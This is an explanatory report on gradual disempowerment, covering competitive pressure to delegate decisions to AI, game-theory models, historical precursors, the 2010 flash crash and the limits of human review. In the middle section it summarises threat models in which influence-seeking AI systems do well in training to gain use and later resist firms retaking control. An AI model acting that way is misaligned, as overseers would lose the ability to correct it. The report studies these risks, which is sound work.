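# Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose control to automated systems without a takeover

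## What does it mean to lose control gradually?

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI systems replace them, until they can no longer regain it. It involves no machine rebellion or single decisive event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and made the fullest case for the danger. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the idea to a general audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

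A wholesaler, a welfare ministry and a family might each let an AI system do a little more every year. The wholesaler's system begins by drafting purchase orders for a buyer to sign. The buyer corrects fewer and fewer of them, so the firm stops requiring a signature on small orders. A few years later the system is choosing suppliers and setting prices. After the directors overrule it on a large contract and lose money to a rival that followed its own system's advice, they do not overrule it again.

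The ministry first uses the system to write letters to claimants. Then the system ranks claims by the risk of error, decides the plain cases, and eventually drafts changes to the rules, since no official has read as many files. A new minister who wants different rules finds that nobody on her staff can tell her what problems they would cause. The family first asks an assistant about electricity tariffs, then lets it pay the bills, and later takes its advice on schools and doctors. The children get most of their news and some of their comfort from it.

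Each step left somebody better off, and a person agreed to it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the same pattern in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. The leaders who adopt AI first "don't experience disempowerment — they experience success", and their success pushes competitors to follow. One wholesaler with good purchasing software is not a catastrophe, but the scenario is about what happens if nearly every firm, ministry and family makes the same change and none of them can reverse it.

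### How it differs from takeover, misuse and concentrated power

Most writing about AI catastrophe concerns something faster. In a takeover, AI systems that seek power seize control comparatively suddenly, perhaps after a period of hiding their aims. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods. The other familiar danger is misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm deliberately, for example through a cyberattack or a new biological weapon.

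Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems do what their users ask and those users mean no harm. This makes it a separate problem, and it is also why many people doubt it.

Power concentration, in which a small group of people gains control while everyone else loses it, is closer to gradual disempowerment, but it leaves some humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power in this way, but they add that much of the power could pass to the AI systems themselves, at the expense of humans generally. The wholesaler's directors, who did well out of the early rounds, would then lose too. The two outcomes could look alike for a long time, and some critics think concentrated human power better describes the danger.

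### Alignment, influence and disempowerment

Researchers on AI risk mostly use "alignment" for a property of a single AI system. A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its developer or user wants. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole societies. In their sense, an economy, a culture or a state is aligned to the degree that it produces what the people living in it want. This report calls that property societal alignment. It does not imply justice, and Kulveit and colleagues say they are not calling present institutions ethical. A society can lack societal alignment even if every AI system in it has intent alignment. The wholesaler's system may order exactly the stock that the directors asked for, and every other firm's system may follow its instructions equally well, while the economy as a whole produces less and less of what people need.

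People keep their society aligned with their interests, to the extent that it is, through two kinds of influence. Explicit influence is the deliberate steering people do when they vote, strike, boycott or legislate. Implicit influence is what people have because a social system cannot run without their work, taxes, consent or attention. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which shoppers in rich countries can reliably buy although no parliament arranged it. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee because shoppers have money, and shoppers have money mainly because they too can do useful work. Implicit influence also limits states, since even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence does more than explicit influence to keep a society aligned, and that people underrate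 it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The loss could come in two degrees. Under relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth and comfort but hold a shrinking share of influence. They might live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income while wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy and AI systems make most of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues draw a cultural parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and communication are in some ways livelier than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. For example, AI-run industries might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing expensive even while the economy was booming by standard measures.

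Either degree could amount to an existential catastrophe, which is a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction qualifies, and on this view so does a future in which people live comfortably but can never again direct the world's resources to ends they choose. Because the loss must be permanent, a terrible century followed by a recovery would not count.

### The argument in six claims

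Kulveit and colleagues present their case as a sequence of steps. Some describe the world as it is, and others forecast what AI will do to it.

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. This is an empirical claim about the present. 80,000 Hours, allowing for wars and pollution, supports it by pointing to larger populations, greater wealth and longer lives.
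2. Two things maintain this rough fit: deliberate human action, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. This is empirical too, but it is a claim about causes, and a much harder one to check.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, people will lose some of both kinds of influence, and outcomes may drift away from what they want. This is a prediction, and a conditional one.
4. Where social systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. The existence of bad incentives is a matter of observation; the rest is forecast.
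5. The systems depend on one another, so that misalignment in one can worsen it in others. History supplies cases, such as the tobacco industry's long use of its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. That AI would strengthen the effect is again a prediction.
6. If several systems drift together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe. Here a prediction comes joined to a judgement of value.

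The argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. If this is right, automation removes the main support of societal alignment, whatever anyone intends. But if institutions serve people mainly because of constitutions, property rights and habits of decency, people might stay in charge long after their labour had stopped mattering. No society has ever run without human labour, so there is no clean way to test this. The nearest comparison that Kulveit and colleagues offer is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and so has less need of its taxpayers' goodwill. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks.

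The argument depends nearly as much on the interdependence claim. Without it, an obvious solution would be for the state to tax AI-run firms and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only shift the burden, because citizens who live on state payments give the state leverage over them and lose the leverage they had as taxpayers. The claim about AI systems chasing bad incentives is less important, because people could gradually lose control even if it were false, though more slowly and with less harm.

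Two further premises are not in the list. The first is that people will actually be replaced, which the third claim treats only as a condition. Kulveit and colleagues argue for it separately, mainly by pointing to competition between firms and between states. The second is that the loss of control will be permanent. They expect this because people who have lost the means to influence outcomes have also lost the means to regain that influence. That seems right about the end of the process, but it is much less obvious about the years before, when voters, workers and officials would still have some influence.

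### What control could mean

What it means to lose control depends on what control is. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that academics, AI companies and governments discuss the loss at length without first defining control. The older definitions they collect come from particular fields. In military usage, control is authority that a commander exercises over subordinate organisations. In engineering, it means manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired.

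These definitions lead to different conclusions about the ministry. The minister has kept her formal authority, since she still signs the rules, but if control means the ability to change an outcome, she has lost it when her instructions no longer alter what claimants receive. A third test, which neither definition quite captures, is whether she can take the decision back by switching the system off and having officials do the work again. A minister might hold full authority and usually get the outcomes she wants, yet fail this test because the officials who knew how to do the work left ten years ago.

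Chin and colleagues propose a broader definition. To be in control is to "set and get goals", which means choosing plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The goals can't be things that are certain to happen anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise doesn't control the sunrise. Four conditions follow, and the ministry could fail any of them.

The minister must be able to set goals and to reset them when she changes her mind. She needs a working control loop, which consists of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. If she learns about claimants only from the system's own summaries, the sensing is already weak. She also needs what cyberneticians call requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to cope with the disturbances that arise. And the parts of her organisation must have goals that fit together. Her ability to take a decision back depends on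 at least two of these conditions, because resetting a goal has no practical effect if she has no staff to pursue it.

One consequence is that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Judges in those courts are less able to establish the truth, but no AI has gained the control they lost. Another consequence is that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of decision. The wholesaler's buyer may have lost control of purchasing while the owner keeps it, or the owner may have lost it too but still decide whether the firm exists.

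The definition is broad. Under it, as Chin and colleagues note, the potential for losing control has existed for a long time and does not require superintelligence. Many small losses are therefore poor evidence of gradual disempowerment, which would require losses that extend to goals that matter to humanity as a whole and that people cannot reverse. The definition does settle the case of people whose wants are met whatever they do. They do not control that outcome, just as people who enjoy the sunrise do not control it.

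### Older versions of the idea

The fear of living in comfort without control is old. In June 1863, the writer Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat people kindly and thought people would probably be better off. Butler saw the change coming "day by day", as more people spent their lives tending machinery. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, it proved the servitude had already begun. This is an early version of the test of whether people can take a decision back. But Butler expected kindness because machines would go on needing people to feed, repair and build them. The 2025 argument is about what happens when machines no longer need people.

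In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in separate rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies what they want. They serve it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", each knowing his own duties, and nobody understands the whole Machine. A Central Committee still announces new policies, but it merely yields to pressures whose origin no one knows. When the music develops a fault, a woman named Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which offers to forward her complaint in its turn. Before long she hears the fault as part of the melody. Her son Kuno, who sees their position more clearly, tells her that the Machine would let them die if it could work without them.

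Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, cited Butler in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* and added a concern about speed. He granted that people can in principle criticise whatever a machine does, but pointed out that the criticism may come long after it is of any use. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner has the authority to stop the line at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

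Langdon Winner looked at the people rather than the machinery. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977), which studies the theme of runaway technology in political thought, has a section on "technological drift". Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the technical means available, as Mars Hill Audio explains in its introduction to an excerpt from the book. In later work he wrote of "technological somnambulism", in which people sleepwalk through the remaking of the conditions of their lives.

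*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the closest early statement of this idea. In the passage, humanity would neither hand power to the machines on purpose nor have it seized. People would "drift into a position of such dependence" that they had no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions, and by then turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In a second scenario, which people cite less often, humans keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite has that control, and everyone else is superfluous because nobody needs their work. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was troubled by it. He learned on the next page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the crimes murderous but admitted to seeing some merit in the reasoning.

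Most of these writers feared that people would come to depend on machines. Kuno's remark and Kaczynski's second branch also include the idea that the danger begins when the system stops depending on people, which Kulveit and colleagues made the centre of their argument. They draw on the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea that such a process could count as an existential risk. His 2002 classification of existential risks included "whimpers", slow ones in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. Bostrom thought whimpers deserved early attention, however long they took, because choices made soon might determine whether they happened.

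### Collapse, or institutions that keep working

The most similar contemporary idea is the accumulative hypothesis of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who contrasts it with the "decisive" risks of sudden takeover. Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of both gradual accounts. On this account, AI systems cause many harms, each well short of catastrophic: manipulation, security threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights. These harms converge and reinforce one another, making society less resilient. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers an irreversible collapse.

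Gradual disempowerment need not end in a breakdown, as Forster's story does when the beds fail, then the air and the light, and finally everything. Kulveit and colleagues describe states with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, whose citizens have nonetheless lost any real say. The institutions keep working but stop serving people, or serve them only while it is convenient.

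Jedlička objects that both accounts leave out the opposition such changes would provoke and include only feedback that makes matters worse. This objection may well apply more strongly to Kasirzadeh's version, where the harms are visible and give people more to be angry about than a ministry that pays every claim on time. The two accounts also call for different remedies. Backup systems and better security would help a society survive a shock, but they would not return a decision to the people who used to make it, and they might make the system that replaced those people harder to remove.

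## Why would people hand over decisions if everyone ends up worse off?

The usual answer is competition. A firm may know that its whole industry would be safer with people in charge, yet lose money if it alone keeps them there. Kulveit and colleagues rest much of their case on this pressure. It is also the easiest part of the argument to put into numbers, and the results are less bleak than one might expect.

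### How competition rewards delegation

The wholesaler's purchasing system costs less than the buyers it replaces. Part of the saving comes from the law, which requires employers to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and to meet safety standards, but imposes few equivalent costs on software. The system is also faster. If it places an order in a second and a buyer takes an hour to check it, the check becomes the slowest step in the business and looks more wasteful as the system improves.

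A firm can run a thousand copies of a good purchasing system for the price of the computing, at all hours and in every country where it trades, whereas a good human buyer takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to prefer businesses that can grow in this way. The firms that delegate most then attract more money, which they can use to cut prices or buy competitors. By then, firms that still require human approval pay more for their decisions, take longer to make them and raise money on worse terms. Their directors can delegate too or let their firms shrink. Either way, less of the market stays under close human control, even if all of those directors think delegation is a mistake.

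Any cheaper method spreads this way, and people are usually glad when one does. The outcome is bad only if each firm's decision does damage that falls partly on others.

### Ten firms and a temptation

Suppose that ten firms each make a profit of 10 a year when all of them keep people in control of decisions. A firm that drops human control gains 5 a year but costs every firm, itself included, 1 a year. This loss might arise because, with fewer people who understand the business, an error shared by several firms' systems takes longer to find and does more harm. A firm's yearly profit then depends on its own choice and on how many of the other nine have dropped human control.

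| Other firms that have dropped control | Profit if this firm keeps control | Profit if this firm drops control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 |

If only one firm drops control, it earns 10 + 5 − 1 = 14, and the other nine fall to 9. If all ten drop control, each earns 10 + 5 − 10 = 5, half of what it had at the start. Whatever the others do, a firm earns 4 more by dropping control than by keeping it, because it collects the whole gain of 5 and bears only 1 of the damage. The last firm to keep control does worst, earning 1 when it could earn 5. If it needs 2 to stay solvent, it must drop control or fail.

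In general, let b be a firm's private gain from dropping control, c the resulting cost to each firm, and n the number of firms. Dropping control changes the firm's own profit by b − c and the industry's total profit by b − nc. When c < b < nc, each firm gains by dropping control, but all of them are worse off if they all do it. In the example, 1 < 5 < 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

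Firms in the same trade deal with each other repeatedly, which changes the result. Suppose the ten firms face this choice every year, and each keeps control until one hands it over, after which they all hand it over permanently. Let d be the value a firm puts today on a unit of next year's profit. Keeping control brings in 10 every year, worth 10/(1 − d) in total. Handing it over first brings in 14 once and 5 every year afterwards, worth 14 + 5d/(1 − d). Keeping control is worth at least as much if 10 ≥ 14(1 − d) + 5d, which simplifies to d ≥ 4/9. The general formula for this threshold is (b − c)/((n − 1)c).

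So control survives as long as firms value a pound next year at about 44 pence or more today, and ordinary firms are much more patient than that. But the calculation assumes that everyone sees a defection at once. If the others take two years to find out, the defector collects 14 twice, and the threshold rises to about 67 pence. If they take four years, it rises to about 82 pence. Delegation is easy to hide, since a firm can have someone keep signing decisions without reading them. The temptation to defect also grows as the systems improve. With a private gain of 8, the threshold would be about 78 pence even if detection were immediate.

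When firms face this choice repeatedly, they can cooperate to keep human control, but they may not. If each firm expects the others to give up control, they will all give it up. The threat of retaliation deters a firm from defecting only if the firms that kept control would survive to retaliate, and they may not if the first defector uses its lead to drive them out of business.

The model's conclusion would not hold under several real conditions. If b falls below c, a firm has no reason to hand over decisions. This could happen if the systems do the job badly, customers pay extra for human judgement, or courts make a firm pay for the harm its system does to others. A fine of more than 4 would also remove the incentive, but only if the firm expects inspectors to catch it. If they catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed 20.

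b can also exceed nc, in which case the ten firms gain by dropping control together and face no dilemma. This could easily happen where the damage falls on workers or citizens, whose losses appear in no firm's accounts. Repeated play would then protect nobody, because the firms would have no loss of their own to prevent. If profits instead fell from 10 to 5 because AI let the firms undercut one another on price, their customers would be better off, and it would be odd to call that disempowerment. The game supports the larger argument only where c stands for something that people have really lost, such as the ability to find and correct a shared mistake.

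### Goals that are easy to measure

Unlike the ten firms, real firms don't know exactly what they stand to lose. In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether Bob should vote for Alice. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it will improve the pursuit of measurable goals faster than the pursuit of the others.

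A police force might judge itself by the number of complaints it receives and by how safe people say they feel. It can improve both figures by preventing crime, or by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate that work too, and the new system pursues a measure of its own. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

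The problem is worse than in the simple game because the gain of 5 appears in this year's accounts, while the cost of 1 may not appear at all. A firm that relies on its accounts would give up control even where the cost c is larger than the gain b, so firms could harm themselves even outside the range where the dilemma strictly holds. They would also struggle to punish a defection whose effects they could not see.

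The second half of Christiano's essay considers systems that seek influence. Developers search through a vast number of possible systems and keep those that perform well in training. A system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because that is how it gets used, so training might select such systems without anyone intending it. He finds this very plausible but doesn't know how often it would happen. One reason for reassurance is that training changes successful systems in small steps, so they might acquire roughly the right aims before they were sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

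If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would mostly make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. People could also lose control without a visible catastrophe, if military leaders gave an order one day and nothing happened. In the game, some of the systems that firms had delegated to would then have an interest in preventing the firms from taking back control.

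Christiano presents both halves of "What failure looks like" as accounts of what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment. The second half ends in something close to a takeover. The first is closer to gradual disempowerment and requires much weaker assumptions, since organisations were meeting their targets by the wrong means long before they had computers.

### Firms that trade mainly with each other

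In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes in detail how competition could take an economy out of human control. In his scenario, software companies sell a management assistant that turns out to be able to do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster, so they increasingly deal with one another, first in materials, construction and utilities, and then in factories whose robots can build almost anything. These firms form a "production web" that can run without any input from firms outside it. They automate nearly all their workers' jobs, give the workers generous retirement packages, and sell people an abundance of cheap goods.

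Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies. This leaves no paper trail for auditors to follow, and regulators lose track of what the firms are doing. The law offers little help, because courts judge monopolies largely by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the firms' aims do not include human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. Eventually the web uses up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

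Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the web's firms. Those countries boom, and stricter ones loosen their rules or lose significance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and someone who wanders off soon rejoins, but the group still gets there. Aligning or shutting down one firm's system would therefore do little, because another firm would take over its part.

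The production web also changes the payoffs. In the simple game, dropping control is worth 5 to a firm however many others have done it. If automated firms prefer to deal with one another, the gain starts small and grows as more firms join. Suppose it is worth 0.5 to a firm for each firm that has moved, itself included, and each move still costs every firm 1. The first firm to move then falls from 10 to 9.5. The second breaks even by moving, and from the third onwards moving pays. If all ten move, each earns 5, as before. People could stay in control of an industry like this for decades, then lose it quickly after two or three firms moved for some other reason, such as a subsidy. A regulator would do best to concentrate on those first few firms. Once all ten had moved, it would have to persuade nearly all of them to return at once, since a firm that went back alone would fall from 5 to 1.

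The weakest part of the story is its explanation of what all the production is for. If firms' systems obey the owners, it is hard to see why those systems would use up water that the owners drink. Perhaps each board, afraid of being slower than its rivals, tells its system to consult the board less often, so that small departures from what the owners want accumulate unnoticed. That would explain a drift away from the owners' wishes, but it falls well short of explaining extinction.

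### Why it is hard to go back

If people disliked the results, they could probably reverse all this in the early years, but delay makes it harder. One reason is what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Once a task looks likely to be automated, people stop learning it and firms stop paying for training, even though the software can't yet do the job. A student who expects purchasing to be automated by the time she is 30 will study something else, and the wholesaler, expecting the same, takes on no trainees. Ten years later there are few experienced buyers to hire, so automation looks necessary even if the original forecast was wrong.

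A firm also loses knowledge when its last buyers retire, such as which suppliers cut corners and why it left one of them in 2019. The purchasing system may have complete records that a newcomer still couldn't learn the trade from. Professionals who stay in their jobs may lose skills too. Meanwhile, suppliers that once waited two days for an answer now expect it within seconds, and a competitor has based its prices on that speed.

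The game can represent this as a cost of returning to human control. If all ten firms returned together, each would earn 5 more every year. A firm that values next year's profit at nine-tenths of this year's would pay up to 50 for that. But the cost of rehiring and retraining rises as the people who could teach the work retire. Once it passes 50 per firm, the firms would stay automated even if they all regretted the change and trusted one another completely. These rising costs are a better reason to expect the change to last than competition alone, because an agreement could end the competition but would not bring back the staff.

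### The flash crash

In share trading, people handed over decisions and later recovered part of the control they had lost. By 2010, computer programs carried out most US share trading. Human dealers could not compete with programs that reacted in thousandths of a second, so the big trading firms had all switched to using them.

On 6 May 2010, when markets were already nervous, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The two US market regulators found in a joint report that September that the company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The program used volume, which is easy to measure,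 as a sign of willing buyers, but there were hardly any. In one 14-second period, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the contract's price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. The Dow Jones index reached its lowest point a minute or two after the pause, down almost 1,000 points, or roughly 9 per cent. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered within half an hour, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. People still dispute how much the fund's program was to blame. US prosecutors later accused a London trader of contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

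Circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, had existed since the late 1980s, but this fall was too small to trigger them. Within weeks regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual large shares that moved by 10 per cent in five minutes. By 2013 they had replaced these pauses with price bands that move with the market, and had set the first market-wide halt at a fall of 7 per cent. In March 2020 falls of that size halted US share trading for 15 minutes on four days.

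The reform gave people time to think and a way to stop the market. It did not return trading to human dealers, and nobody seriously proposed that it should. These halts are automatic, so people control only the threshold that triggers them. The halts can also backfire, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 pauses made it harder to price funds that hold many shares.

Still, regulators could halt trading for every firm at once, so that none lost business to its rivals, as a firm that paused alone would have. The circumstances were unusually favourable because the regulators had authority over the whole market, the harm appeared within minutes in prices that everyone was watching, and powerful investors were among the losers. All of these conditions may be missing when a welfare ministry slowly loses control of its own rules.

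### How strong does competition have to be?

The mechanism depends on enough competition to put those who keep people in charge at a disadvantage, and some markets lack it. A water company with a legal monopoly can keep its engineers in charge and pass the cost on to its customers. Where the law requires a doctor or pilot to make a decision, no competitor can gain an advantage by automating it, at least in theory.

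The number of firms also matters, though less than one might think. Suppose each firm's decision to drop control does total damage of 10, shared equally among all the firms, with everything else unchanged. With a hundred firms, cooperation lasts if they value next year's profit at least about half as much as this year's. With three, a quarter as much is enough. With two, each firm bears half the damage it causes, which cancels its gain of 5, so neither is tempted to drop control. The greater advantage of a small group is probably that its members can watch one another, but competition law may forbid them to agree to cooperate.

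*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) applies this reasoning to the dozens of people who run the few states and companies that lead in AI. Davidson asks why they would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. They deal with each other repeatedly, so cooperation could be stable. Governments can regulate the companies, and AI systems might help the parties agree. Davidson finds no concrete trade-off that would force these people to accept their own permanent disempowerment, and expects the same pressures to disempower most other people while leaving this group in charge.

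This objection is good against the claim that everyone loses, but weaker against the claim that most people do. Davidson also describes the scenario most favourable to the other side, with about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds more adapting their systems for particular customers, and several rival blocs of countries. People who distrust the systems use them less and found fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Everyone else gradually adopts beliefs that justify what they are already doing. So many parties would find it far harder to agree, and the threat of retaliation would do little to deter a small firm whose owners expected to sell it in two years.

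Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that keep people in charge to serve mostly as stopgaps, because such rules give up some of the value that AI could have produced. The more value a rule gives up, the more a firm gains by evading it. In the ten-firm game, if better systems raised the private gain from 5 to 20, the fine needed to deter a firm would rise from just over 4 to just over 19. Their expectation is probably right for office work, where inspectors can't easily see who made a decision, but it may be too pessimistic for trades where they can.

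Weak competition does not guarantee human control either. The welfare ministry has no rivals, but it still delegated decisions to save money and clear its backlog. However, an organisation without rivals can reverse that choice without falling behind.

### Competition between states

Firms can escape the dilemma because a government can impose the same rule on all of them, but states have no government above them. The argument therefore raises an old dispute about technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than societies shape technology. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that whether this view holds depends partly on scale. People in a particular place can make uncompetitive choices for a time, but across many countries and long periods, economic and military competition limits which choices last. A country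 might keep human officials for a generation and still have little effect on how most of the world is governed.

In *Anarchy as Architect* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), MacInnes and colleagues argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support the flourishing of their people, and that under such pressure "what is effective becomes mandatory". A technology that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it makes unequal forms of state more competitive. On this view, nobody has to choose the bad outcome, because states that treat their people better but compete less well lose ground. The pressure is likely to be greatest in defence, where falling behind can cost a state its independence.

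How well competition explains the handover of decisions depends on how intense the competition is, which varies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete, and so how willing leaders are to speed up the adoption of new technology. Leaders adopt it partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. If so, the pressure to delegate should ease when states feel safer, and a treaty that made them safer could slow delegation even if it didn't mention AI.

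## Does a human reviewer keep real control?

An official who reads a claim, forms a view and sometimes refuses the system's recommendation is making the decision. If she approves the claim because the system recommended it, the recommendation determines the outcome, even though she has the same formal authority. Many organisations that competition has pushed to delegate would say that people still make the decisions because people still sign them, but the official signs in both of these cases.

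### From advice to exceptions

The welfare ministry could move from the first situation to the second without changing anyone's job title. At first, the system suggests an outcome and the official still works through the file. Then the system prepares the whole decision, and she can approve or reject it without reading the file. Later, the system issues decisions itself and she checks a sample. Finally, she sees only the cases the system marks as unusual, and it decides the rest.

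A human reviewer can prevent fewer mistakes as she reviews fewer cases. While she approves every case, she can stop a mistake before it affects anyone. When she checks only a sample, she finds mistakes afterwards, and only in the cases she happens to draw. Once she handles only the exceptions that the system flags as uncertain, she never sees the cases it got wrong with high confidence.

A pilot in Utah goes through several of these stages on a fixed schedule. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a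 short list of treatments applied to the skin.

Loosening human review in stages makes sense if each stage supplies evidence for the next. If the physician finds no serious error in 500 patients, and would have recognised one, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3 in 500, or 0.6 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). That is reassuring for acne cream, but not for a drug that might kill one patient in 200.

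### What one reviewer can check

When software makes decisions faster than people can read them, organisations have to start reviewing only a sample. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) make 100,000 decisions a day, that is 0.24 per cent of the total. Reviewing every decision would take about 417 people working without a break.

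| Reviewers | Share of decisions they can check at two minutes each | Time per decision if they must approve all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 | 2.4% | 2.9 seconds |
| 100 | 24% | 29 seconds |
| 417 | 100% | 2 minutes |

An organisation that bought the agents to save on staff is unlikely to hire 417 people to watch them. If it hires ten and requires human approval for every decision, each of them has to sign off on one about every three seconds. Chin and colleagues count time and reach, as well as force, among the capacities that control requires. Each reviewer may have full power to reverse any decision but has time to use it on very few.

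The reviewer can still estimate from her sample how often the agents go wrong. If 1 per cent of their decisions are mistaken and she recognises every mistake she sees, she will find about 48 in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to place the error rate between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. But the agents will have made about 20,000 mistakes in that time, so the review helps almost none of the people affected unless somebody uses its results to fix the system.

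Rare errors can go unnoticed for much longer. If one decision in 10,000 does serious harm, the agents harm ten people a day. A day's random sample has about a 2.4 per cent chance of including any of those cases. On average, the reviewer would see the first such case after 42 working days, when the agents had harmed about 420 people.

She could do better by checking the cases where mistakes are likely. If the system sends people the 1 per cent of cases with the lowest confidence scores, five reviewers can handle them. This works as long as low scores are a good guide to errors. But a fault in the data or the rules can produce thousands of similar errors with high scores, so an organisation that reviews low-scoring cases also needs to review a random sample.

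Even unlimited time would not guarantee better decisions, because reviewers also make mistakes. Let e be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, h the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Review improves accuracy only if h × e is greater than f × (1 − e). For example, if a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a reviewer corrects half its errors but overturns 1 per cent of its correct decisions, then in 10,000 cases she will correct 50 errors and introduce 99 new ones.

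As systems improve, managers may remove human review in good faith because it lowers measured accuracy. But measuring accuracy requires already knowing which decisions are correct. When a new minister wants different rules, or the system has been pursuing the wrong aim, the ministry needs people who know the files well enough to identify the wrong decisions. Review can be worth keeping for that reason, even after the errors it corrects no longer justify its cost.

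### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with advice that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which was deliberately wrong. When the advice was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

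Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to judge its output critically. The researchers gave them six written cases and advice from a chatbot that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the rest.

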